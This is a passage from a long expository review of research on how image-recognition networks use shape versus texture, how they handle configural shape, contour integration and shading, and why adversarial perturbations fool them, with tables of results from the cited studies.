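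In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) nevertheless argues that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture, because their filters are local and pooling discards exact positions. He trained small networks to distinguish striped squares from dotted circles, a task that can be solved using either shape or texture. When he swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture, and they recognised texture alone better than shape alone. In the accompanying paper, *Position*, he suggests that most evidence for shape bias reflects local fragments rather than whole shapes. This is consistent with the standard ResNet-50's high accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle.

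His experiment gives less support to the claim about architecture. It included a ViT and a network with no convolutional filters, and both also recognised texture alone better than shape alone. The images may partly explain this result. When Wolff and Wolff trained a small ResNet on simple shapes, textures and colours, it relied most on whichever covered the most pixels. Making the large features small and the small ones large reversed which ones it relied on more.

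## Whether networks see the shape of a whole object

A network can use shape without representing the shape of a whole object. For example, a network that detects a camel's hump, which is a short stretch of contour, can often classify the animal correctly without using the hump's position. To represent global shape, the network must also capture how the hump, neck and legs fit together. Psychologists call sensitivity to this arrangement configural processing.

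Researchers can separate the two abilities by making two kinds of change to an image. The first keeps the parts intact but rearranges them, for example by moving the camel's legs onto its back. The second keeps the arrangement but distorts the parts, for example by making the whole outline jagged. A classifier that only adds up local contours should recognise the camel with misplaced legs but fail on the jagged one, while a classifier that relies on global shape should do the reverse. Neither change isolates one ability perfectly, because moving parts, like shuffling tiles, creates new contours where they meet, and a jagged edge can look like fur.

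### Scrambled silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested two CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-19, on pictures of objects that people named easily despite little or no normal surface detail. VGG-19's five best guesses included the right category for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only 7 when the silhouettes were white on black. They included it for only 2 of 40 outline drawings and 2 of 20 glass figurines. Its top guess for a glass goose was "web site".

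The errors suggested that the networks used small pieces of outline. One silhouette showed a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, and VGG-19's guesses included a warplane, a stretcher and a studio couch. These objects have straight edges, but their overall shapes are nothing like a bear's. Local contours could also explain an earlier, more favourable result. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to fine differences in shape, including the kinds of edge property on which Biederman based his theory of parts. A network can detect many of these properties, such as whether a line is straight, from a small region of the image.

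Baker and colleagues then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made one version of each with its parts rearranged and another with a sawtooth outline. Ten people saw the rearranged versions and another ten saw the jagged ones, each set mixed with intact silhouettes of other objects. The table gives the share of silhouettes that people named correctly and the number for which VGG-19's top five guesses included the right category. People's scores for intact silhouettes come from the group that saw the rearranged ones.

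| Silhouettes | People, one second | People, unlimited time | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 95% | 6 of 6 |
| Parts rearranged | 23% | 37% | 5 of 6 |
| Outline jagged | 92% | 97% | 0 of 6 |

The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 28% for people's accuracy on the rearranged silhouettes. VGG-19 failed only on the shirt, for which its guesses included "sweatshirt". The rearrangement had some effect on the network, since the correct category's probability was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. But people and VGG-19 responded to the two changes in opposite ways.

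Six silhouettes and one network are a small basis for a general conclusion, and part of the difference between people and the network may come from the answers each could give. People could write anything, and all of them noted that the scrambled objects were not real examples of the category. One described the violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar". VGG-19 had to choose among 1,000 categories, none of which described a scrambled object. The jagged outlines hid the original contours, but VGG-19 probably also treated the sawtooth edge as evidence of curly fur, since it often labelled these images as poodles or curly-coated retrievers.

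In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder made a simpler change to silhouettes of animals. They cut each one in half horizontally, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves, which left nearly all the local contours intact. According to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, these "Frankenstein" animals confused people but not CNNs. The method has limits. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) points out that flipping half of a symmetrical animal changes nothing, and that a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

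Training on photographs may weaken a network's response to global shape. When a large figure is made of small elements, such as a big letter made of little ones, people usually notice a change in the large figure more easily than a change in the elements. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) looked for this "global advantage" in the distances between a network's representations of different images. They found it in VGG-16 with random weights, but not after training on ImageNet.

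### The same tiles, two different animals

Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which local evidence should be useless. It uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles in different arrangements, such as a wolf and an elephant. A classifier that only adds up evidence from separate tiles must give both pictures the same label, so it gets at least one wrong.

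To make the pairs, the researchers used an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, the generator estimates the noise as if the picture were a painting of a wolf. It then rearranges the tiles and estimates the noise again as if the picture were a painting of an elephant. It moves this second estimate back to the original arrangement and uses both estimates to determine what to remove. After many steps, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

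The test has 72 pairs and nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is

CSS = pairs with both pictures labelled correctly / all pairs

Random guessing would give 1/9 · 1/9, or about 1.2%. Unlike shape bias, this score cannot rise just because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table compares four of them. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images with captions.

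| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captioned images | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Unlabelled images | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled images | 61.3% | 5.5% |

EVA-CLIP, another network trained with captions, also scored 77.8% in its largest version, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best networks came close to the score of people, who saw each picture for 0.75 seconds and then chose among nine icons. SigLIP and the ViT trained on labels are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP recognised both animals in 56 pairs and the other ViT in only 17.

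Methods that raise shape bias had little or no effect on this score. These included training on stylised or adversarial images and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer. Doshi and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and often found small fragments rather than the whole object. A network can therefore favour shape over texture and still rely on the shapes of small parts.

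A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The pictures are paintings in black on a grey background, and some networks may score badly because they are poor at recognising paintings. A network that recognised half of the pictures, with its errors spread at random, would get both pictures right in only about 25% of pairs. A network that ignored arrangement would score zero, so even ResNet-50's 12 correct pairs suggest some sensitivity to how the tiles fit together.

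Some of that sensitivity could come from new local contours formed where neighbouring tiles meet. BagNet's low score suggests that details up to 33 pixels wide are not enough to identify many animals. But each tile is 64 pixels wide, and a network that recognised a face formed by four neighbouring tiles could do well without using the rest of the animal. High scores are good evidence that a network combines information across tiles, but not that it represents the complete outline.

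Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' embeddings, a test that does not depend on naming the animal. They used three kinds of pair: different animals made from the same tiles, different animals made from different tiles, and the same animal made from different tiles. In early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same tiles had the most similar embeddings. By the last layers, two wolves made from different tiles had more similar embeddings than a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles, and sharing tiles no longer affected similarity. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same tiles remained the most similar through the last layers.

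### Switching off long-range attention

Patches in a ViT exchange information only through self-attention, so researchers can block exchanges over certain distances and measure the effect. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2, one layer at a time. When each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps, the configural score fell sharply, most of all in the middle layers. When they blocked these nearby exchanges instead, the score hardly changed. The ViT trained on labels, which already had a low score, depended less on distant exchanges.

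Doshi and colleagues concluded that exchanges between patches more than two steps apart are both necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's performance. The experiment supports necessity better than sufficiency, because the other layers kept all their short-range attention. The cutoff for "long-range" is also low. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so two steps cover 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram tile, and some of the exchanges counted as long-range take place inside a single tile.

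In *When Models See Wholes*, a follow-up study of what these exchanges do, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) developed a method for separating information about where a patch is from information about what it shows. In networks with high configural scores, the spatial layout of the patches stays intact into the deeper layers, while information from distant patches changes how the network represents what each patch contains. For example, the network might represent a dark curve as an ear because there is an eye below it, while still keeping track of the curve's position. Removing the influence of distant patches in the middle layers made the configural score collapse.

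This resembles the parts-and-objects view more closely than anything in the scrambling experiments with VGG-19 does. Biederman's cup and pail have the same parts, so a network needs both kinds of information to tell them apart.

### Broken outlines and bare silhouettes

Networks do much worse when they have only pieces of an outline. People can recognise an object from disconnected pieces because they see the pieces as parts of one continuous line, an ability called contour integration. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on images from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. The researchers first showed people highly fragmented black-and-white versions, then gradually made these more complete until people could identify the object.

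Both people and networks were perfect on the original colour images. On the fragmented images, people's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on how much of the contour remained. Most networks stayed only slightly above chance (about 8%) at every level of fragmentation. All the networks did far worse than people, and some had trouble even with complete contours.

People did better when the fragments were short lines that followed the direction of the contour than when they were dots, which have no direction, as we would expect if they were joining the pieces together. Some networks did too, so a few may integrate contours to some extent, but this seemed unrelated to how well a network recognised objects in general. Herzog and colleagues take the results to mean that a system can recognise objects without contour integration, and ask whether the two processes might be separate in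 people as well. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* gives more weight to the difference between people and networks, presenting it as one reason why people adapt better to unfamiliar conditions.

In a comparison published in the journal *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues also found a gap between people and networks when the outline was complete. They tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 altered images from 48 everyday categories, according to a Swiss newspaper report, Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some images were plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the objects' internal details but destroyed the usual outline. Every network did worse than people on silhouettes, and none matched the human pattern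 of successes and failures across all the conditions.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the near-human scores on anagrams, because the pictures contain different information. An anagram wolf has eyes, a muzzle and painted shading inside its outline, all of which are missing from a silhouette or a broken contour. A network could be good at relating internal parts and still be poor at recognising an object by its edge alone. Near-human anagram scores are therefore not enough to show that SigLIP or DINOv2 perceives shape as people do.

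### Shading and three-dimensional form

An object's shape is also visible inside its outline, because light falls differently on surfaces that face different ways. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested whether networks use these differences in light. They rendered 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, such as elephants and mugs, from 12 angles each, and covered each object with the texture of another category. In one set of images they kept the object's shading and the shadows its parts cast on one another, and in the other they filled the silhouette with flat texture.

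Adding shading raised the average share of images that five networks classified by shape from 35% to 46%, and lowered the average share they classified by texture from 27% to 19%. People's accuracy at naming shapes rose from 87% to 92%. The best network was a ViT trained on about 300 million images, which classified 62% of the shaded images by shape.

However, people and networks had different tasks. The researchers told people to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another. The networks received no such instruction and gave a single answer, which could match either. Cutler and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the whole gap. Without shading, the networks named either the shape or the texture for only about 61% of the images, so they would still score below people's 87% even if every texture answer counted as a correct shape.

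Shading could help an observer work out an object's solid form, or it could simply make the picture look more like familiar photographs. If it reveals solid form, it should help most when an unusual angle makes the outline hard to recognise. It did for people, raising their accuracy from 85% to 94% at unusual angles but making no difference at familiar ones. The networks gained more at familiar angles (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points), so Cutler and colleagues concluded that networks use shading as another surface pattern. The human result is hard to interpret because people were already 95% accurate at familiar angles and had little room to improve. But the conclusion about networks agrees with Jacob and colleagues, who found no human-like processing of three-dimensional shape in CNNs trained on ImageNet.

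The ViT contained shape information that its answers did not reflect. When Cutler and colleagues retrained only its last layer to name the shapes of shaded objects, it classified 97.7% of the shaded images correctly and 83.4% of the flat ones. Retraining the whole network gave accuracy above 97% on both. These figures exceed or come close to people's, but the same 100 computer models of objects appeared in training and testing, so the network may have learned these particular objects rather than a general way of recognising a mug or an elephant.

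### Architecture, training data and task

Kayyam argues that no amount of extra data will make a purely feed-forward CNN sensitive to global shape, and that networks need new designs that relate distant parts of an image. Some evidence points that way. The networks with the highest configural scores were all ViTs, in which distant patches can exchange information from the first layer. In Cutler and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary ViT relied on texture least, and Swin, a transformer whose patches exchange information only within local windows, relied on it most. Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes* reports a similar result for 3D shape recognition. When researchers removed parts of the design one at a time, the critical one was the part that promotes combining information across the entire shape.

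But architecture alone does not explain the results. SigLIP and the ViT trained on labels have nearly the same design, yet their configural scores differ by 54 percentage points. Swin had also trained on far fewer images than the ViT it lost to, so the difference in data could explain that result too. Cutler and colleagues note that the amount of training data also strongly affects contour integration. But Doshi and colleagues' anagram tests included CNNs trained on collections of around a billion images, and none was among the highest scorers, so data was not enough by itself. The best explanation at present is a combination of long-range attention and training with captions or without labels. To separate the two, researchers would have to train a CNN with the same images and objective as SigLIP.

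The task can also determine which arrangements a network needs to notice. A network can often identify an ImageNet category from one distinctive part, but all faces have eyes, a nose and a mouth. Jacob and colleagues compared networks of similar design using the Thatcher effect, in which a face with upside-down eyes and mouth looks grotesque when the face is upright but fairly normal when the whole picture is inverted. They calculated

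Thatcher index = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

where d is the distance between a network's representations of the normal and the altered face. If the distance is 6 when the faces are upright and 4 when they are inverted, the index is 0.2. A network trained to recognise faces had an index that rose through its layers and stayed high at the end. In a network trained on ImageNet, a positive index appeared in some intermediate layers but became slightly negative in the last two, and a network with random weights showed no effect. Training on faces may therefore encourage configural processing, although the face network had also seen mostly upright faces, and familiarity with upright eyes and mouths could produce much of the effect.

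Another possibility is that networks lack the kind of experience children learn from. Babies see blurred images, which preserve large shapes but not fine texture. Cutler and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with varying amounts of blur, partly to imitate babies' vision. It relied on texture only slightly less than the ordinary version did. For flat images, 41% of the answers that correctly named either the shape or the texture named the texture, compared with 44% for the ordinary network.

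Movement may matter more than blur for learning shape. *Computational origins of shape perception* reports that networks trained on the visual experience of human adults and newborn chicks learned to perceive shape. The researchers removed different kinds of experience from the training data and found that the important ingredient was a variety of views linked in time. An animal gets such views as it moves around an object, but a collection of unrelated photographs doesn't provide them.

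Neither experiment tests whether the order of a child's experience matters. The ResNet-50 was trained on sharp and blurred photographs mixed at random, whereas a baby's vision starts blurred and gradually sharpens. A direct test would train two networks on the same images, one from the most blurred to the sharpest and the other in random order, and compare them on anagrams, broken contours and texture.

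## What adversarial images show about the features in use

An adversarial image is one that someone has changed slightly to make a network mislabel it. The change can be too small for people to notice. A network may label such a picture of a cat "truck" even though the cat's outline, ears and fur are all still there, so the label must also depend on something that people do not see or do not use.

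### How a small change can alter a label

The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose score is the dot product of its weights with the pixel values. Suppose we may shift each value by at most e. The score rises most if we shift values up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Value i then adds e · |wᵢ|, so

largest change in score = e · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

With weights (2, −1, 3) and e = 0.1, the best shifts are (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the score rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

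A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 and every weight has a size of 0.001, shifting each value by 4/255 (about 0.016) in the direction that raises the score can raise it by about 2.4, although no single value contributes more than 0.00002. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically changes by only about 0.006. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail on a carefully chosen pattern that is just as faint.

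The same arithmetic applies to a network built from ReLUs, as long as the change is too small to switch any unit on or off. The weights are then the difference between two categories' templates, and the change affects the classification if it reverses which category scores higher.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues first documented adversarial images systematically in 2013. They found that the same images could also fool networks with other architectures and training sets, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial images work mainly because networks behave almost linearly and have very many inputs. Their proposal explains how tiny changes can add up, but not what a network has learned that makes it sensitive to those particular changes.

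### Why they looked like proof of shallow matching

We might expect a network that recognised a cat by its parts to give the same answer as long as the parts stayed the same. Adversarial images change the answer while leaving the parts intact, so they seemed to show that good test scores were misleading. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the worry that a network trained to recognise birds has learned a strangely shaped set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds.

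According to the essay, the way adversarial images transfer between networks fits poorly with the natural explanation that networks overfit to quirks of their training images. Networks that overfit separately would be unlikely to make the same mistakes, just as careless programmers working separately would be unlikely to all write the same bug.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how large these sets of images are. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave a category a probability above 90%. After collecting many such images, they calculated how many dimensions the images varied in:

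d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the images along direction j. If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, d is (1 + 1 + 0)² / (1 + 1 + 0) = 2.

The images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a category varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a category varied in about 10. CLIP gave a similar result at full resolution. Images that it matched very closely to a caption varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. The figure was about the same when the caption was a string of meaningless letters.

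If the set of images that a network assigns to a category nearly fills the space of possible images, every picture lies close to that set, and a small change can move the picture into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool, as this explanation predicts. However, photographs are an imperfect stand-in for everything people would call a cat, since people also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures. A CIFAR-10 network also has no way to answer "none of these". The results show that networks accept many images that people would reject, but they don't show which features the networks use on real photographs.

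### Features that look like noise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial images exploit features that really do help to classify photographs. They defined their terms for two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

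E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E means the average over images. A useful feature is robust if it still points to the right label, on average, after the most harmful permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on unaltered images, but the worst permitted change to those images removes or reverses the correlation. Suppose ear shape has an average correlation of 0.8 with the correct label, and the worst permitted change lowers it by 0.2. Ear shape is robust because 0.6 remains. A faint pixel pattern might start at 0.5 and fall by 0.9 to −0.4, and would then indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature.

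To test whether such patterns are useful, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that a standard network assigned them to a different category, then relabelled each one with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the new labels in two ways. In the first, they picked each label at random, so the visible object was almost no help in predicting it. In the second, they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". The visible object then predicted the new label, but a network that learned this rule would call ordinary dogs cats and fail the test. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and from a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories.

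| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks were trained only on images whose labels looked wrong to people, yet they classified far more CIFAR-10 test images correctly than the 10% expected from guessing. Some features that look like noise to people therefore generalise to ordinary test images, and sensitivity to them is not just a result of memorising the training set.

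The experiment does not show whether these features would also help with sketches or photographs from another camera, because the test photographs came from the same source as the originals.

The results also suggest why adversarial images made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images altered for a ResNet-50 under the fixed rule. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this training set, as we would expect if those architectures pick up non-robust features similar to the ResNet-50's.

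### Leaks and bugs

The journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. One concern was that the alterations might contain faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple classifier on the altered images using only features he could prove were robust. With the random labels, it was 23.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, so part of the result in that version comes from robust features. With the fixed rule, it was 6.8% accurate, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-rule figures in the table, though lower, are therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

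Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without the alterations. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it was 63.1% accurate on test images, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, with its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on these was 49.7% accurate on the test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels reflected what the first network had learned. He also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 91% accuracy, using only pictures of clothing that another network had labelled as digits.

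In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that one network was learning the other's features. They argued that this supported their case, because if the first network's mistakes had come from useless features, the second would have learned nothing that worked on ordinary images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, created this kind of useless alteration. His altered images fooled one network while ten others of the same design still classified them correctly. They fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial images. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network was only 2.5% accurate on correctly labelled test images, because it had learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels.

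Nakkiran also found a case in which memorisation made a network vulnerable to adversarial images. He trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was hard to fool. Once it had fitted the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 to each pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image, although a simple rule would still have classified the images correctly after changes of 0.9.

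Engstrom and colleagues agreed that adversarial images can come from such "bugs" and said they had never meant to deny it. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction, separating adversarial images that use non-robust features from those that exploit blind spots of a particular network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the relabelling experiment to medical pictures.

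### Useful for one kind of training

A feature that helps to predict labels may carry little information about the object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* by making two versions of CIFAR-10, one with mainly robust features and one with mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's embeddings and compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same method achieved on the original images.

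Every method kept at least 79% of its normal accuracy with the robust version, but the worst method kept only 31% with the non-robust version, even though the non-robust features worked well for training with labels. Adversarial images transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained in different ways.

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This narrows the 2019 result without overturning it. These features still predict the labels of new photographs, but they do not seem to capture the structure a network needs to reconstruct an image or fill in its missing parts.

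Li and colleagues also questioned the other half of the original evidence, Ilyas and colleagues' report that ordinary training on images with only robust features produced a robust network. When Li and colleagues used a stronger test, such networks had little robustness, so the training images cannot be the only source of vulnerability to adversarial images.

### Interference between features

Another explanation is that networks detect sensible features but read them inaccurately. When features share units, as in superposition, their directions overlap. The reading for feature j is then

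reading = aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aⱼ is how strongly feature j is really present, and the sum adds interference from every other feature i, whose direction vᵢ overlaps with vⱼ. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. If a small change to the image activates each of them at a strength of 0.1, together they add 100 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as a real cat would. Ordinary photographs seldom activate so many unrelated features in just the right combination.

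Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are easier to fool because of superposition, which means representing more features than they have units. In small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units, those that packed in more features were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist adversarial changes reduced the packing. For ResNet-18, they had only indirect evidence. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately, which suggests that their features overlap less, and adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as ordinary ones in the last stage. They could not change superposition directly in a network of this size, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

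Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more specific prediction. If interference is responsible, altering a truck image so that the model classifies it as a car should also raise or lower the scores of unrelated categories, in a pattern that we can calculate from the overlaps between the final category weights. They trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the category scores. The correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was 0.89 when this layer had two units for the ten categories, and 0.16 when it had ten.

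The network with two units was only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten, so the prediction worked best in a network that few people would use. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, so the effect can occur in more ordinary designs. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly cautions that a formula for the best attack does not show that superposition causes the weakness.

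If adversarial images fool a network because of non-robust features, the network relies on patterns that people do not use. If they fool it because of interference, the network could have good detectors for ears and wheels whose readings an adversarial change corrupts. Both explanations could be true. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that a network trained to resist adversarial changes drops its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to share the same units.

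### Training networks to resist

The most common defence is adversarial training. Instead of reducing a network's error on the training images themselves, it reduces the error on the most harmful permitted version of each one:

minimise E[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

In adversarial training, any feature that a small change to the image can reverse leads to errors, so the network has to rely on other features. Ilyas and colleagues describe this training as a way to build in a human preference, because people chose which changes should not matter.

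A network's gradients, which are also its templates, often look like noise after ordinary training but show more recognisable structure after adversarial training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. A person would understand the changes that fooled it, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7.

Adversarial training can also raise shape bias without making a network better at recognising shapes, as Kim, Lee and colleagues found with REFINED-BIAS.

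Making networks resistant to adversarial images also reduces their accuracy on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. We would expect this if adversarial training removes features that help with ordinary images. However, *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which these non-robust features mislead ordinary networks and robust networks do better.

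Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a strong set of automated attacks, which alter the images to cause errors. In Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, the best ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of 62.1% when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. Its ordinary accuracy was 78.8%, so the attacks succeeded on about a fifth of the images it otherwise classified correctly. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 75.3% for changes of up to 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. The newest networks in the comparison date from 2024. The figures cover only one kind of small change, and they are upper limits because a stronger attack might succeed where these failed.

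### Fine detail and broad structure

Many adversarial changes look like fine-grained noise, so networks may be vulnerable partly because they use detail that people ignore. Researchers describe detail by its spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness varies across an image. For example, the row of pixels (5, 3, 5, 3) is the sum of a constant brightness of 4, which has the lowest possible frequency, and an alternating pattern of +1 and −1, which has the highest. Blurring the row removes the alternating pattern and leaves the constant 4.

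*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) explains that the human visual system detects patterns with parallel filters, or channels, each tuned to a band of spatial frequencies. It also cites evidence that a network's robustness is related to the frequencies it uses. Engstrom and colleagues discuss an experiment in which networks learned to classify images from their high-frequency component alone, which means little to people. When Wolff, Klein and colleagues blurred the input to a CLIP model, its errors became more like people's.

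Frequency is probably not the whole explanation, though. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) separates the two in CNNs trained with neural data, which suggests that a network can become more robust for reasons other than the frequencies it relies on.

### Whether the same changes affect people

People rarely notice the changes that fool ordinary networks, but changes designed to fool robust (adversarially trained) networks can affect people too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo altered photographs to change the answers of these networks. People who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

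These changes were larger than those in most adversarial images. They measured up to 30 in straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values, whereas two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The result shows that robust networks and people are sensitive to some of the same changes, but not that they draw the line between categories in the same place.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching the output of an image generator for pictures that two robust networks confidently placed in different categories, such as lion and race car. They made 1,008 of these pictures using four networks, and 60 people chose between the two categories for each picture they saw.

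Each picture was made so that two of the four networks gave opposite answers. Each network matched people's choices on these pictures 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the majority choice of other people matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Exactly one of the two networks agreed with any given person on each picture, so the networks' average had to be 50%. Scores this close to 50% show only that none of the four networks was consistently closer to people than the others.

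A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 81.3% for people with one another. These networks therefore share some of the features that people use, but on unusual pictures they still put many objects in categories that most people would not choose.

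## Recognition under corruption, new settings and new viewpoints

An adversarial image is a worst case, because someone has searched for the small change that most harms the classifier's accuracy. In ordinary use, a classifier is more likely to be given an image with fog, a cluttered kitchen or a chair lying on its side.

Corruption, new settings and new viewpoints affect different features. Noise and blur damage fine detail but leave outlines and large parts visible, so they should most harm a network that relies on local texture. A new setting removes the usual background, so it should expose shortcuts that depend on it. An unusual viewpoint changes an object's outline and hides some of its parts, but its material looks much the same. A network that recognises parts should cope as long as enough of them remain in view, whereas one that compares images with stored views should fail if its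 training photographs showed only the usual viewpoints. On the strong template view, accuracy in all three cases depends on how far a picture lies from the training images, so training on similar pictures should be the main remedy.

### Training on one kind of noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three CNNs on photographs altered in twelve ways. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose among 16 everyday categories. The networks did about as well as people on pictures without colour and slightly worse on pictures with reduced contrast. People did much better than the networks on noisy, blurred or rotated pictures.

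The researchers then trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single kind of alteration. Every copy far outperformed people on the alteration it had trained on, but this skill seldom carried over to other alterations. Uniform noise changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. Both look like grain to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

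Training on a wider range of alterations did not solve the problem. Two networks trained on every alteration except one of the two kinds of noise recognised only 11% to 14% of objects under the noise left out of their training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues did not formally test people on salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people find the two kinds about equally hard.

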